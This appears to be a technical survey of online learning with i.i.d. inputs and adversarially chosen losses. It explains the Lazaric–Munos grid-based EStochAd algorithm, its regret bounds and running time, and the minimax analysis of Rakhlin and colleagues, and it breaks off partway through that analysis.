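# Online learning with i.i.d. inputs and adversarial loss functions

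## The problem and the ideas it uses

In online learning, a learner makes predictions one at a time and learns after each one how wrong it was. The theory has two classical versions. In statistical learning, the cases to predict and their correct answers come together from one fixed probability distribution. In adversarial online learning, an opponent may choose both. *Hybrid Stochastic-Adversarial On-line Learning* (Lazaric and Munos, 2009) posed a problem between the two. Its motivating example is a company that wants to predict which customers will buy a new phone. The company knows each customer's age, sex and salary, and over the medium term these profiles look like draws from a stable population. But customers' preferences can shift when a competitor releases a product, in a way that nobody can model statistically. The problem therefore treats the profiles as random and lets an opponent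 choose the answers.

In the hybrid setting, inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), while an adversary controls the losses. Random inputs help so much that, up to logarithmic factors, a learner facing adversarial yes-or-no answers can do as well, relative to the best fixed rule, as one facing random answers. In October 2026, Buzaglo and Hazan showed in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* that a learner can achieve this with one call per round to a standard optimisation routine.

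### The protocol

Fix a distribution D over inputs, a number of rounds T, and a hypothesis class H, which is the set of prediction rules the learner competes with. In *Learning with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, the journal version of their paper, Lazaric and Munos (2012) define round t as follows.

1. An input x_t arrives, a fresh independent draw from D. Both the learner and the adversary see it.
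2. The adversary chooses a loss function ℓ_t, which puts a loss between 0 and 1 on every possible prediction.
3. Without seeing ℓ_t, the learner picks a hypothesis h_t, possibly at random, and predicts h_t(x_t).
4. The learner pays ℓ_t(h_t(x_t)) and then sees the whole function ℓ_t.

Step 4 describes full information, where the learner can work out the loss every other prediction would have incurred. Under bandit information, it sees only the loss of the prediction it made. In binary classification, the main case, predictions are 0 or 1, the adversary chooses a label y_t, and a wrong prediction has loss 1. The learner does not know D. If it also cannot draw extra samples from D, it is distribution-blind, and its only information about D comes from past inputs.

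The learner's goal is small regret, the difference between its total loss and that of the best single hypothesis in hindsight:

R_T = Σ_t ℓ_t(h_t(x_t)) − min over h in H of Σ_t ℓ_t(h(x_t)).

Regret is relative, so a learner can have small regret even if it is often wrong. If the labels are coin flips, any learner is wrong about half the time, but its regret can still be small because no hypothesis in a modest class does much better. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, regret over T rounds is at most T. A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per round goes to zero.

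Changing one step gives each of the two classical problems. If x_t and its label are drawn together from a fixed distribution, the pairs are i.i.d., and the learner can succeed simply by predicting with the hypothesis that has made the fewest errors so far. If the adversary may also choose x_t, the problem is fully adversarial, and the same method can fail completely even on very simple classes.

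### What the adversary may know

Results in the hybrid setting depend on how much the adversary has seen when it chooses a label. The weakest adversary is the oblivious one, which fixes all T loss functions, as functions of the input, before play begins. The label of x_t can then depend on t and x_t, but on nothing else that happens in the game.

An adaptive adversary can base its choice in round t on x_t and on all past inputs and predictions. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2024), in *Oracle-Efficient Hybrid Online Learning with Unknown Distribution*, write the regret it can force as a sequence of nested operations: an average over x_1, the worst case over y_1, an average over the learner's random prediction, and then the same three operations for each later round up to T. The order of the operations determines what the learner and the adversary each know when they act.

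Obliviousness is a substantial assumption here, as Buzaglo and Hazan point out, because it makes the adversary commit before seeing any of the sampled inputs. An adaptive adversary can pick a labelling rule that treats the inputs already drawn differently from all the others. A distribution-blind learner relies on the past sample, which is then a poor guide to that rule.

The strongest adversary sees all T inputs before it chooses any label, while the learner still gets the inputs one at a time. *Expected Worst Case Regret via Stochastic Sequential Covering* (Wu, Heidari and colleagues, 2022) studies this case. It takes the worst-case regret over all label sequences for each input sequence, then averages over input sequences. A regret guarantee against any of these adversaries also holds against weaker ones, and a lower bound also holds against stronger ones.

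In the protocol above, the adversary labels x_t after seeing it. This gives it the same power as committing, before x_t is drawn, to an arbitrary function r_t from inputs to labels. At the start of round t, the adversary's plan assigns a label r_t(x) to every input x that might arrive, so it can write down r_t before the draw and x_t will get the same label. Conversely, an adversary that has committed to r_t can wait for x_t and output r_t(x_t). The function need not be smooth, and it may depend on everything that happened in rounds 1 to t − 1. If the adversary randomises, the same argument holds with a random function. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, define the hybrid adversary in this form, as a distribution over labels conditional on the past and on x_t.

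The equivalence holds only if the learner's current random draw stays hidden until the label is chosen. An adversary that saw the draw could always choose the opposite of the learner's prediction, making randomisation useless. The adversary may still know the learner's algorithm, and hence the probability of each prediction at each possible input. In Buzaglo and Hazan's protocol, the learner draws fresh randomness after the adversary has chosen its losses. When predictions are numbers p between 0 and 1 and the loss is |p − y|, there is no draw to hide, because the loss already equals the expected error of predicting 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2026) uses such numerical predictions. In its protocol, the learner moves first, the adversary commits to r_t knowing the learner's strategy, and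 then x_t arrives.

For the learner, seeing x_t and then predicting is likewise equivalent to announcing a function from inputs to predictions before seeing x_t, as Rakhlin and colleagues remark, as long as the learner may announce any function, not only a member of H.

Once r_t is on the table before the draw, x_t is a fresh sample as far as r_t is concerned. Each hypothesis then has a definite expected loss in round t, namely the average of ℓ(h(x), r_t(x)) over a new x from D, where ℓ(p, y) is the loss of predicting p when the label is y. Summing these averages gives a second kind of regret:

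Σ_t E_x[ℓ(h_t(x), r_t(x))] − min over h in H of Σ_t E_x[ℓ(h(x), r_t(x))].

This is the expected-loss regret. It is often easier to bound than the regret on the observed inputs, so several proofs bound it first and then use the result to bound the other. This approach fails against an adversary that sees all inputs in advance, because its label for x_t may depend on x_(t+1), and no function fixed before x_t is drawn describes that label.

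### Thresholds on the unit interval

A small example shows how much depends on who chooses the inputs. Let the inputs be numbers in [0,1], and let H be the class of all thresholds h_θ with θ in [0,1], where h_θ predicts 1 if x ≥ θ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose first that the adversary also picks the inputs and that the learner is deterministic. The adversary starts with x_1 = 1/2. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary answers 0, which is consistent with every threshold above 1/2, and presents x_2 = 3/4, the midpoint of the remaining interval. If the learner then predicts 0, the adversary answers 1. The thresholds between 1/2 and 3/4 are consistent with both answers, and the next input is 5/8. Each round halves the interval of consistent thresholds but never empties it. After T rounds the learner has made T mistakes, while some threshold has made none, so the regret is T.

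Randomising only halves the damage. Let the adversary keep bisecting but choose each label by a coin flip. The learner's prediction is independent of the flip, so it expects T/2 mistakes, and some threshold still fits every label; *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) includes this construction. The adversary does not even have to watch the game. In a variant from *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems* (2023), it flips all T coins beforehand, works out the inputs as

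x_t = 1/2 + Σ_(s<t) ε_s 2^(−s−1), where each ε_s is +1 or −1,

and takes x_(T+1) as the true threshold. Inputs and labels are then all fixed in advance, and the learner still expects T/2 mistakes. Each x_t gives away the earlier labels, which the learner knew already, and says nothing about its own. What ruins the learner is therefore the placing of the inputs. Adaptivity has little to do with it.

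Now let the inputs be i.i.d. from any distribution, with labels from one fixed threshold θ. By round t the learner has seen t − 1 labelled inputs. These determine the label of x_t unless x_t falls between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1, which means that no earlier input lies between x_t and θ. Of all t inputs, including x_t, at most two are immediate neighbours of θ, one on each side. Because the inputs are i.i.d., each is equally likely to be the last, so x_t is next to θ with probability at most 2/t.

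Summing 2/t over the rounds gives about 2 ln T uncertain rounds in expectation. For T = 1,000 the sum is 15.0, compared with the 500 mistakes that coin-flip bisection forces. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) uses this symmetry argument for a learner that may decline to predict.

The calculation applies only when some threshold fits all the labels perfectly. In the hybrid setting, the adversary can choose any labels, so there may be no true θ and no label that the learner can deduce. The learner then needs a method that handles arbitrary losses.

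### Exponential weights

The standard such method, for a finite class of N hypotheses, is exponential weights. Each hypothesis carries the weight exp(−η × its total past loss), where η > 0 is a learning rate, and in each round the learner picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to its weight. The expected regret is at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and the choice η = √(8 ln N / T) makes this √((T ln N)/2), which is of order √(T log N).

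The proof follows the total weight W. At the start every weight is 1, so W = N. At the end W is at least the weight of the best hypothesis, which is exp(−ηL*) if its total loss is L*. In between, round t multiplies W by the average of exp(−η × loss) under the learner's own probabilities. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, bounds that factor by exp(−ηm_t + η²/8), where m_t is the learner's expected loss in the round. Multiplying the T factors together gives

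exp(−ηL*) ≤ N · exp(−η Σ_t m_t + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives the bound. Lazaric and Munos quote a version for the realised regret, which holds with probability 1 − β and has an extra term √((T/2) ln(1/β)).

The argument doesn't depend on the inputs, so the bound holds for any sequence of losses, including those of the fully adversarial problem. The bound also grows slowly with N. With T = 10,000 rounds, it is about 186 for 1,000 hypotheses and about 263 for a million. However, N must be finite, and there are infinitely many thresholds. Bisection shows that no choice of η would make the method work for them when the adversary picks the inputs.

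### Measuring an infinite class

An infinite class may behave in only finitely many ways on the inputs that occur. For binary classes, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d measures how varied this behaviour can be. A class shatters a set of inputs if its hypotheses realise every possible labelling of the set, and d is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have d = 1, because they shatter any single interior point but no pair of points, since no threshold labels the smaller point 1 and the larger one 0.

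By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eT/d)^d different label patterns on T inputs, for T ≥ d. For thresholds (d = 1), the bound is eT, and the true number on T distinct interior points is T + 1. For d = 5 and T = 1,000, there are 2^1000 conceivable patterns, but the bound is about 5 × 10^13, and its natural logarithm is only 31.5.

A learner that knew all T inputs beforehand could keep one hypothesis for each pattern and run exponential weights on those hypotheses. The growth bound limits the number of patterns, so the regret would be of order √(dT log(T/d)). For thresholds and T = 1,000, the regret bound is about 63. In the hybrid setting the learner does not know the inputs beforehand, so the algorithm of Lazaric and Munos builds its finite set of hypotheses from past inputs, and its regret is of order √(dT log T).

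When the adversary chooses the inputs, the right measure is the Littlestone dimension rather than the VC dimension, as thresholds show. Goel and colleagues define it through mistake trees, which are full binary trees with an input at each internal node and branches labeled 0 and 1 below it. A class shatters a tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some hypothesis agrees with all the labels on the path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters. An adversary can use such a tree by presenting the input at the current node and then moving along the branch that the learner did not predict. If some hypothesis fits all the labels, the number of mistakes the best learner makes equals this dimension up to a constant factor.

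Bisection gives a mistake tree for thresholds, with 1/2 at the root, 1/4 and 3/4 on the next level, and so on to any depth. Thresholds therefore have infinite Littlestone dimension, although their VC dimension is 1. The VC dimension of a class is never larger than its Littlestone dimension, because putting the i-th input of a shattered set of size d at every node on level i gives a shattered tree of depth d.

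Random inputs don't help if the VC dimension is too large. In their 2022 paper, Wu and colleagues give the example of the class of all functions on [0,1] that equal 1 on at most T points and 0 elsewhere, which has VC dimension T. If the inputs are drawn uniformly and the labels are coin flips, any learner has an expected loss of T/2, but some function in the class always fits all T labels.

That example suggests another way to measure a class, by how well it fits pure noise. Let σ_1, …, σ_T be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. The Rademacher complexity is

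rad_T(H) = E[ sup over h in H of (1/T) Σ_t σ_t h(x_t) ],

where the average runs over the i.i.d. inputs as well as the signs. A single hypothesis scores zero, since the signs cancel on average. The class in the last example scores 1/2, because some member equals 1 exactly where the sign is positive. For a class of VC dimension d the value is of order √(d/T), up to logarithmic factors. Unlike the two dimensions it depends on D, and it makes sense for hypotheses with real-valued predictions. Rakhlin and colleagues bounded the regret of the hybrid setting directly in terms of it. Conventions differ between papers: Wu and colleagues in 2024 take the worst inputs instead of random ones and do not divide by T.

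### Covers and optimisation oracles

Keeping one hypothesis per label pattern is the simplest case of a cover, a finite set of predictors that reproduces every hypothesis on the relevant inputs. The predictors need not belong to H. In a sequential cover, each member g can use the whole history x_1, …, x_t to predict in round t, and for every hypothesis h and every input sequence some g agrees with h in all T rounds. In 2022, Wu and colleagues weakened this to a stochastic sequential cover, which only requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the inputs, all hypotheses simultaneously have matching members. For real-valued hypotheses, agreement to within some α is enough. A learner with a cover G can run exponential weights on its members and, for bounded losses, gets regret of order √(T log |G|), plus small terms for the draws on which the cover fails and for any error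 α.

Covers determine what regret is possible, but using them takes a lot of computation. Exponential weights has to store and update a weight for every member of G, so its running time grows with |G|, even though its regret grows only with the square root of log |G|. In statistical learning, people handle very large classes without listing their members by calling an optimiser that searches the class for a good fit to the data.

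An optimisation oracle, also called an ERM (empirical risk minimisation) oracle, is an idealised version of that optimiser. Given a dataset (x_1, y_1), …, (x_m, y_m), it returns the hypothesis in H with the smallest total loss. For thresholds, a simple program can do this by sorting the inputs and trying each gap between neighbours. For other classes the minimisation can be hard, but the theory deliberately sets that difficulty aside by assuming the oracle can do it.

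Papers use several variants. Okoroafor and colleagues use a linear optimisation oracle, which takes inputs with real weights w_i, positive or negative, and minimises Σ_i w_i h(x_i). For binary hypotheses this asks for no more than an ERM oracle for the loss |h(x) − y| that accepts fractional labels. Buzaglo and Hazan show why. Take B at least 1 and at least as large as every |w_i|, and set y_i = (1 − w_i/B)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. Because h(x_i) is either 0 or 1,

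|h(x_i) − y_i| = y_i + (w_i/B) h(x_i).

The first term does not depend on h, so both problems have the same minimiser. A value oracle returns only the smallest achievable total loss, not the hypothesis that achieves it.

An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time when each oracle call counts as one step. Exponential weights on an explicit list of N hypotheses is not oracle-efficient, because its running time grows in proportion to N.

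## 2009 to 2012: grouping hypotheses by their predictions on past inputs

Before 2009, researchers had solved several problems close to the hybrid setting, but none that combined random inputs with arbitrary labels. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2023), in *Online Learning in Dynamically Changing Environments*, trace online learning from random inputs back to work by Haussler and colleagues in 1994. In that work, the inputs are i.i.d. from an unknown distribution, and some hypothesis in the class fits every label. The learner predicts the next label using a graph of the possible label patterns, in which an edge joins any two patterns that differ at a single input. After T rounds its expected error rate is of order d/T, where d is the VC dimension, so its expected total number of mistakes is of order d log T. The 2/t chance of an uncertain round for thresholds is an example of this rate. Later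 authors improved the result but still assumed that some hypothesis fits every label.

In 2006 Daniil Ryabko studied a batch problem in which the labels are arbitrary and each input is drawn from a fixed distribution that depends on its label. Many guarantees for i.i.d. data still hold in that problem. In the hybrid setting, the input is drawn first, and the label need not have any relation to it.

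*Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) gave nearly matching upper and lower bounds on regret for adversarial inputs. For a class with Littlestone dimension Ldim and arbitrary labels, its learner has expected regret of at most √((T · Ldim · ln T)/2), and no learner can guarantee less than order √(T · Ldim). For linear classifiers, the perceptron of 1958 makes at most L + D + √(LD) mistakes on any sequence, where L is the total hinge loss of a comparison classifier and D measures that classifier's complexity. L can be much larger than the number of mistakes the comparison classifier makes, because hinge loss also penalises inputs that it gets right by a small margin.

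None of this helps with thresholds when the inputs are random and the labels arbitrary, because there may be no threshold that fits the labels, and the class of thresholds has infinite Littlestone dimension. Lazaric and Munos solved the problem for every class of finite VC dimension. Their derivation starts with two easier problems.

### Inputs known in advance

If the learner knows the inputs x_1, …, x_T before round 1, it can run exponential weights on one hypothesis per label pattern. Lazaric and Munos call this finite set a grid. The learner can build it one input at a time. First, x_1 splits H into the hypotheses that predict 0 on it and those that predict 1. Then x_2 may split each group again, and so on.

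The best hypothesis in the grid has exactly the same total loss as the best in H, whatever the labels. With Sauer's bound on the size of the grid, exponential weights gives, with probability at least 1 − β,

R_T ≤ √((Td/2) ln(eT/d)) + √((T/2) ln(1/β)).

The second term accounts for bad luck in the learner's own random draws. Thresholds produce 10,001 patterns on T = 10,000 distinct inputs, so the expected regret is at most √(10,000 × ln(10,001)/2), or about 215. Using Sauer's bound instead of the exact count would give 226.

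This does not require random inputs. In *From Batch to Transductive Online Learning* (2005), Kakade and Kalai had already described the same kind of weighting for an arbitrary set of inputs announced in advance.

### An auxiliary sample from the same distribution

Now suppose that the learner doesn't know the inputs in advance but has m auxiliary inputs, drawn independently from D, with m at least T. It builds a grid G from these and runs exponential weights on G. Its regret splits into two parts:

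R_T = [Σ_t ℓ_t(h_t(x_t)) − min over g in G of Σ_t ℓ_t(g(x_t))] + [min over g in G of Σ_t ℓ_t(g(x_t)) − min over h in H of Σ_t ℓ_t(h(x_t))].

The first bracket is the regret of exponential weights against the grid, which the standard bound controls. The second is the grid error, which is how much more loss the best grid member has than the best hypothesis in H. This error was zero when the learner knew the real inputs, but it could be very large with adversarial inputs. For example, if the adversary showed the same input m times while the learner was building its grid, the grid would contain only two hypotheses.

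With i.i.d. inputs, the grid error is small because two hypotheses that agree on one large sample will rarely disagree on another. Let Δ(h, g) be the probability that h and g make different predictions on a fresh input from D. Let Δ_real(h, g) be the fraction of the T real inputs on which they differ, and let Δ_aux(h, g) be the same fraction for the m auxiliary inputs.

The proof relies on uniform convergence, which means that sample averages are close to their expectations for all members of a class at once. On a sample of size n, with probability at least 1 − β, the observed disagreement of every pair of hypotheses is within

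ε_n = 2√(2(2d ln(en/d) + ln(4/β))/n)

of its true value. The factor 2d appears because a pair combines two label patterns, so the number of disagreement patterns is at most the square of the number of label patterns. The bound has to hold for all pairs simultaneously because the best hypothesis in hindsight depends on the inputs and labels that occur. A bound for one pair fixed in advance would not cover it.

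The grid-error argument then has five steps.

1. Take any h in H, and let g be its counterpart in the grid, the member with the same predictions on all m auxiliary inputs.
2. In a round where h and g predict the same label, they have the same loss. In any other round, their losses differ by at most 1. So the total loss of g exceeds that of h by at most T · Δ_real(h, g).
3. By uniform convergence on the real inputs, Δ_real(h, g) ≤ Δ(h, g) + ε_T.
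4. By uniform convergence on the auxiliary inputs, Δ(h, g) ≤ Δ_aux(h, g) + ε_m.
5. By the choice of g, Δ_aux(h, g) = 0.

The grid error is therefore at most T(ε_T + ε_m), which is of order √(Td log m). The labels enter only in step 2, which holds for every possible label. The later steps involve only inputs and predictions, so the adversary has no influence on them.

Adding the two parts, Lazaric and Munos obtain

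R_T ≤ (1 + 8√2) √((Td/2) ln(em/d)) + 9 √((T/2) ln(12/β))

with probability at least 1 − β. In the first coefficient, the 1 comes from exponential weights and the 8√2, about 11.3, from the grid error. The grid error thus accounts for more than nine tenths of the leading term.

For thresholds, the grid-error bound is much larger than the actual error. When T = m = 10,000 and all inputs are distinct, the leading part of the bound is about 2,560. But a threshold and its counterpart lie in the same gap between neighbouring auxiliary inputs, so they can disagree only on real inputs in that gap. The grid error is therefore at most the length of the longest run of consecutive real inputs when all 20,000 inputs are sorted. Every arrangement of real and auxiliary inputs is equally likely, so the length of this run is typically about log₂(10,000), or 13.

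The bound is loose because steps 3 and 4 use an inequality that covers pairs with any amount of disagreement, but h and g agree on the whole auxiliary sample. Counting disagreements directly gives a tighter bound for any class of VC dimension d. If m = T again and a pair disagrees on j of the 2T inputs in the two samples combined, the probability that all j belong to the real half is at most 2^(−j). There are at most (2eT/d)^(2d) disagreement patterns. So with probability at least 1 − β, no hypothesis disagrees with its counterpart on more than 2d log₂(2eT/d) + log₂(1/β) real inputs. The grid error is then logarithmic in T, and the square root in the regret comes only from exponential weights.

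### EStochAd: past inputs as the auxiliary sample

A distribution-blind learner has no auxiliary sample, but it eventually accumulates many past inputs from the same distribution as the future ones. Lazaric and Munos use these past inputs in an algorithm called EStochAd (Epoch-based Stochastic Adversarial forecaster). It divides time into epochs of doubling length, where epoch k runs from round 2^k to round 2^(k+1) − 1. At the start of each epoch, the learner builds a grid from all inputs seen so far and gives every grid member weight 1. It then runs exponential weights on that grid until the epoch ends.

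Doubling keeps the past sample about as large as the coming epoch, which is what the previous argument needs. It also keeps the number of restarts small. With epochs of fixed length s there would be T/s of them, each costing regret of order √s, and the total would grow in proportion to T. With doubling, epoch k costs order √(2^k · d log T), and

Σ_k √(2^k) ≤ (2 + √2)√T,

so the last few epochs dominate the sum. Adding up the regrets of the separate epochs gives a bound on the total regret, because the best hypothesis for each epoch does at least as well there as the best single hypothesis overall. The learner doesn't need to know T, since nothing in an epoch depends on when the game will end.

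Lazaric and Munos also note that a new grid can refine the old one, with each new hypothesis inheriting the weight of the group it came from. They expect this to help in practice, but they could not prove a better bound.

The final theorem in the journal version states that, with probability at least 1 − α,

R_T ≤ (18 + 17√2) √(Td ln(eT/d)) + 9(2 + √2) √(T ln(12(⌊log₂ T⌋ + 1)/α)).

For fixed α, this is of order √(Td log T), so the average regret per round goes to zero for every class of finite VC dimension, including thresholds, however the adversary chooses the labels.

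The constants are large. For thresholds at T = 10,000, the leading term is about 13,400, although regret cannot exceed 10,000. At α = 0.05, the second term adds another 8,800. The leading term alone falls below T only after about 19,200 rounds, and below a tenth of T after about 2.8 million. The theorem is informative about the rate of growth but gives no useful bound for a game of 10,000 rounds.

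Part of the constant is an artefact of the journal proof. The 2009 paper has 18 + 10√2 in the same place, which gives a leading term of about 10,300, even though it starts from a weaker bound for exponential weights. The journal proof drops a factor of 1/√2 when it passes from the auxiliary-sample theorem to the epochs. Restoring this factor lowers the journal version's leading term to about 9,500, but the total still exceeds 10,000 because of the second term.

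EStochAd's regret on thresholds is much lower than the theorem's bound. At T = 10,000 there are 14 epochs, and summing the exponential-weights bound over them, with EStochAd's learning rate, gives about 690. By the run-length argument, the grid errors add fewer than 100 in expectation. The total is under 800, compared with 215 for a learner that knows the inputs in advance.

EStochAd's regret bound, of order √(Td log T), is also close to the best possible. Wu and colleagues proved in 2023 that for some classes of VC dimension at most d, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(dT), so the bound can be improved by at most a factor of order √(log T). Lazaric and Munos found that their bound has the same order as one for fully i.i.d. data, and concluded that adversarial labels do not worsen performance compared with random ones. They attribute this to the definition of the VC dimension,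 which already covers every possible labelling of the inputs.

### Which adversaries the proof covers

The 2009 version of the paper allows an adaptive adversary in a footnote. The 2012 version repeats the footnote but then restricts its results to oblivious adversaries, which fix the loss functions in advance. Read literally, this restriction would even stop the label from depending on the current input, because the 2012 protocol defines loss functions on predictions alone.

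No step of the proof needs the restriction:

- The learner builds each grid from inputs only, and the adversary doesn't control those.
- The grid-error bound holds for all labels at once, as step 2 shows.
- The weight calculation behind exponential weights is valid for any sequence of losses, including one that reacts to the learner's past predictions.
- The high-probability version of that bound also has to control the gap between the learner's actual and expected losses. The learner draws fresh randomness in each round, after the adversary has fixed the label, so this gap has mean zero given everything that came before. The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality, a concentration bound for such sequences, then applies to adaptive adversaries too.
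- The sum over epochs compares the losses that actually occurred, and it makes no assumption about how they arose.

The same reasoning applies to an adversary that sees all T inputs before choosing any label. Wu and colleagues describe the setting of Lazaric and Munos as the i.i.d. case of regret under the worst possible labels for the whole input sequence.

### Many labels and real-valued predictions

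With more than two labels, the algorithm stays the same, but the Natarajan dimension replaces the VC dimension in bounding the number of patterns. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that can each be assigned two different labels so that the class realises every way of choosing one of the two labels at each input. A class of Natarajan dimension d with K possible labels produces at most (eTK²/(2d))^d patterns on T inputs, so the regret is of order √(Td log(TK²/d)), plus a term for the failure probability.

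The grid-error argument needs only a small adjustment. With two labels, exactly one of h and g is wrong whenever they disagree, but with more labels both may be wrong and have the same loss. Step 2 still holds because it is an inequality. The number of labels appears only inside the logarithm, so it has little effect. For d = 1 and T = 10,000, going from 10 labels to 1,000 raises the leading term by about 29 per cent.

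The journal version also treats regression, where hypotheses predict numbers between 0 and B. These hypotheses rarely agree exactly on a set of inputs, so the grid becomes an approximate cover. For every hypothesis f, the cover contains an f′ whose average distance |f(x) − f′(x)| on the past inputs is at most ε. Losses must be Lipschitz with some constant L, which means that changing a prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most L times that amount. L is 1 for absolute loss and 2B for squared loss with outcomes also between 0 and B.

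Complexity is now measured by the pseudo-dimension V. A class pseudo-shatters a set of inputs if one can assign a level to each input so that, for every choice of "above" or "below" at each of them, some hypothesis lies on the chosen sides. V is the size of the largest such set. The proof has the same structure as before:

1. The Lipschitz condition turns the difference in loss between f and f′ into L times the distance between their predictions.
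2. One application of uniform convergence replaces the average distance on the new inputs by its expectation, and a second replaces the expectation by the average on past inputs.
3. The average on past inputs is no longer zero, but it is at most ε.

After t inputs, the uniform-convergence error is of order B√((V log t)/t). Setting ε to this size makes all three errors comparable, and the cover still has at most about t^V members, up to a factor of a constant raised to the power V. The regret is then of order LB√(TV log T). The constant printed in the theorem is 49(√2 − 1), about 20, but summing the epochs gives 49(√2 + 1), about 118.

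Lazaric and Munos also extend the method to learners that see only the loss of their own prediction and to repeated games whose payoffs depend on a random event.

### Running time and the efficiency question

EStochAd updates the weight of every grid member in every round. A grid built from t inputs has up to order t^d members, so epoch k takes about 2^k · 2^(kd) updates, and all epochs together take order T^(d+1). With T = 10,000, that is about 10^8 updates for thresholds (d = 1), which an ordinary computer can handle, but about 10^44 for d = 10. The memory needed grows like T^d.

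The learner must construct the grid as well as update its weights, and how it constructs the grid depends on the class. Lazaric and Munos give a construction for linear classifiers in p-dimensional space. For each choice of p past inputs, the learner computes the hyperplane that passes through them. It then shifts and tilts this hyperplane slightly, without crossing any other input, to obtain all 2^p labellings of those p points. It uses each resulting hyperplane in both orientations. The grid is complete because any linear classifier can be moved, without changing how it labels the inputs, until its boundary touches p of them.

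This produces order T^p classifiers, some of them duplicates. The construction therefore takes no more time than the weight updates, and the overall running time is order T^(p+1). This is slightly better than Sauer's lemma alone would give, because linear classifiers with a free offset have VC dimension p + 1.

For a fixed class, the running time is polynomial in T, but the exponent grows with the VC dimension. The 2012 conclusion lists three open problems. One is whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same regret. Lazaric and Munos conjecture that greater efficiency may lead to worse regret, as it did for Kakade and Kalai, whose efficient algorithm for inputs known in advance has regret of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. The other two problems are to find the most general online problem that is as learnable as the fully random one, and to develop a smoothed analysis that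 would treat the hybrid and adversarial settings as two extremes.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues read this passage as a conjecture and regarded their own oracle-efficient bound of order T^(3/4) as confirming it. The bound shows that an efficient method can succeed at a slower rate, but because it is an upper bound, it cannot show that the slower rate is unavoidable. Buzaglo and Hazan read the passage as an open problem and answered yes, up to logarithmic factors, with their October 2026 method.

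The two later answers also differ from the question in how they measure efficiency. Lazaric and Munos were concerned with actual time and memory, whereas the answers use the number of calls to an optimisation oracle.

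## 2011: the inputs, not the labels, determine the achievable regret

The regret bound of Lazaric and Munos has the same order as one for i.i.d. data, but both are upper bounds, and either could be loose. In 2011, Rakhlin and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the best achievable regret. With absolute loss and a learner that knows the input distribution D, this regret is between T·rad_T(H) and 2T·rad_T(H), where rad_T(H) is the Rademacher complexity of H on i.i.d. inputs and does not depend on the labels.

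The proof treats learning as a repeated game between the learner and the adversary. It bounds the regret when both play optimally, rather than the regret of a particular algorithm.

### The value of the game

In round t, the learner chooses a probability distribution q_t over H, and the adversary chooses a distribution p_t over input-label pairs. The learner then draws h_t from q_t, the adversary draws (x_t, y_t) from p_t, and both see the results. The adversary must choose p_t from an allowed set, which may depend on earlier pairs but not on the learner's moves.

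The game is fully adversarial if the allowed set contains every distribution, and the pairs are i.i.d. if it contains only one distribution, the same in every round. In the hybrid game, the set contains every distribution whose inputs follow D, so the label may depend in any way on x_t and the past. The framework also covers games where random noise is added to the adversary's chosen inputs before the learner sees them.

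The value of the game is

V_T = inf_(q_1) sup_(p_1) E … inf_(q_T) sup_(p_T) E [ Σ_t |h_t(x_t) − y_t| − inf over h in H of Σ_t |h(x_t) − y_t| ].

Each infimum is the learner's best choice in a round, each supremum is the adversary's best reply, and each E averages over that round's draws. An upper bound on V_T means that some strategy guarantees the learner regret of at most that bound plus an arbitrarily small amount. A lower bound means that no strategy can guarantee regret below it.

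### Letting the adversary commit first

The formula is hard to work with because the learner has to choose q_t without knowing p_t. The minimax theorem removes this difficulty by reversing the order of the two choices.

A game with one round and one possible input shows why it does not matter who commits first. Let H contain only the constant predictions 0 and 1. If the learner first commits to predicting 1 with probability q, the adversary picks the worse label for the learner, and the expected loss is max(q, 1 − q). The learner minimizes this by choosing q = 1/2, which gives a loss of 1/2. If the adversary first commits to choosing label 1 with probability p, the learner predicts the more likely label, and the expected loss is min(p, 1 − p). The adversary maximizes this by choosing p = 1/2, which also gives a loss of 1/2.

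The general theorem requires the expected payoff to be linear in each side's probabilities, and the sets of available distributions to be convex and, in a suitable sense, compact. The hybrid game's set of allowed distributions is convex because mixing two distributions whose inputs follow D gives another whose inputs follow D.

Rakhlin and colleagues apply the theorem in every round. The learner now knows p_t when it moves, so it has no reason to randomise and can choose the best hypothesis for p_t. The value becomes

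V_T = sup_p E [ Σ_t inf over h of E_(t−1)|h(x_t) − y_t| − inf over h of Σ_t |h(x_t) − y_t| ].

Here p ranges over all permitted joint distributions of the sequence of pairs, and E_(t−1) is the expectation over the pair in round t, given the earlier pairs. The formula no longer involves the learner's strategy. It compares a forecaster that knows the distribution of each round with the best single hypothesis in hindsight.

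This also means that the adversary gains nothing by watching the learner. Rakhlin and colleagues prove that some rule for generating the data forces the full value without depending on the learner's moves. They call such an adversary oblivious, but its labels may still depend on earlier inputs and labels. The stricter definition used for the hybrid setting rules out that dependence.

### The tangent sequence and random signs

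The next step, sequential symmetrisation, turns this formula into a measure of how well H fits random signs.

1. **Compare each hypothesis with itself.** The forecaster's expected loss in a round is at most that of any fixed h. Using the same h in both sums shows that V_T is at most the largest possible value of E sup_h Σ_t (E_(t−1)|h(x_t) − y_t| − |h(x_t) − y_t|). This is the largest gap, over all hypotheses, between expected and actual loss.
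2. **Draw a second pair.** In each round, draw (x′_t, y′_t) from the same conditional distribution as (x_t, y_t), independently of it given the past. These second draws form the tangent sequence. The expected loss of h is the average of |h(x′_t) − y′_t|, and the supremum of an average is at most the average of the supremum. So the bound becomes E sup_h Σ_t (|h(x′_t) − y′_t| − |h(x_t) − y_t|).
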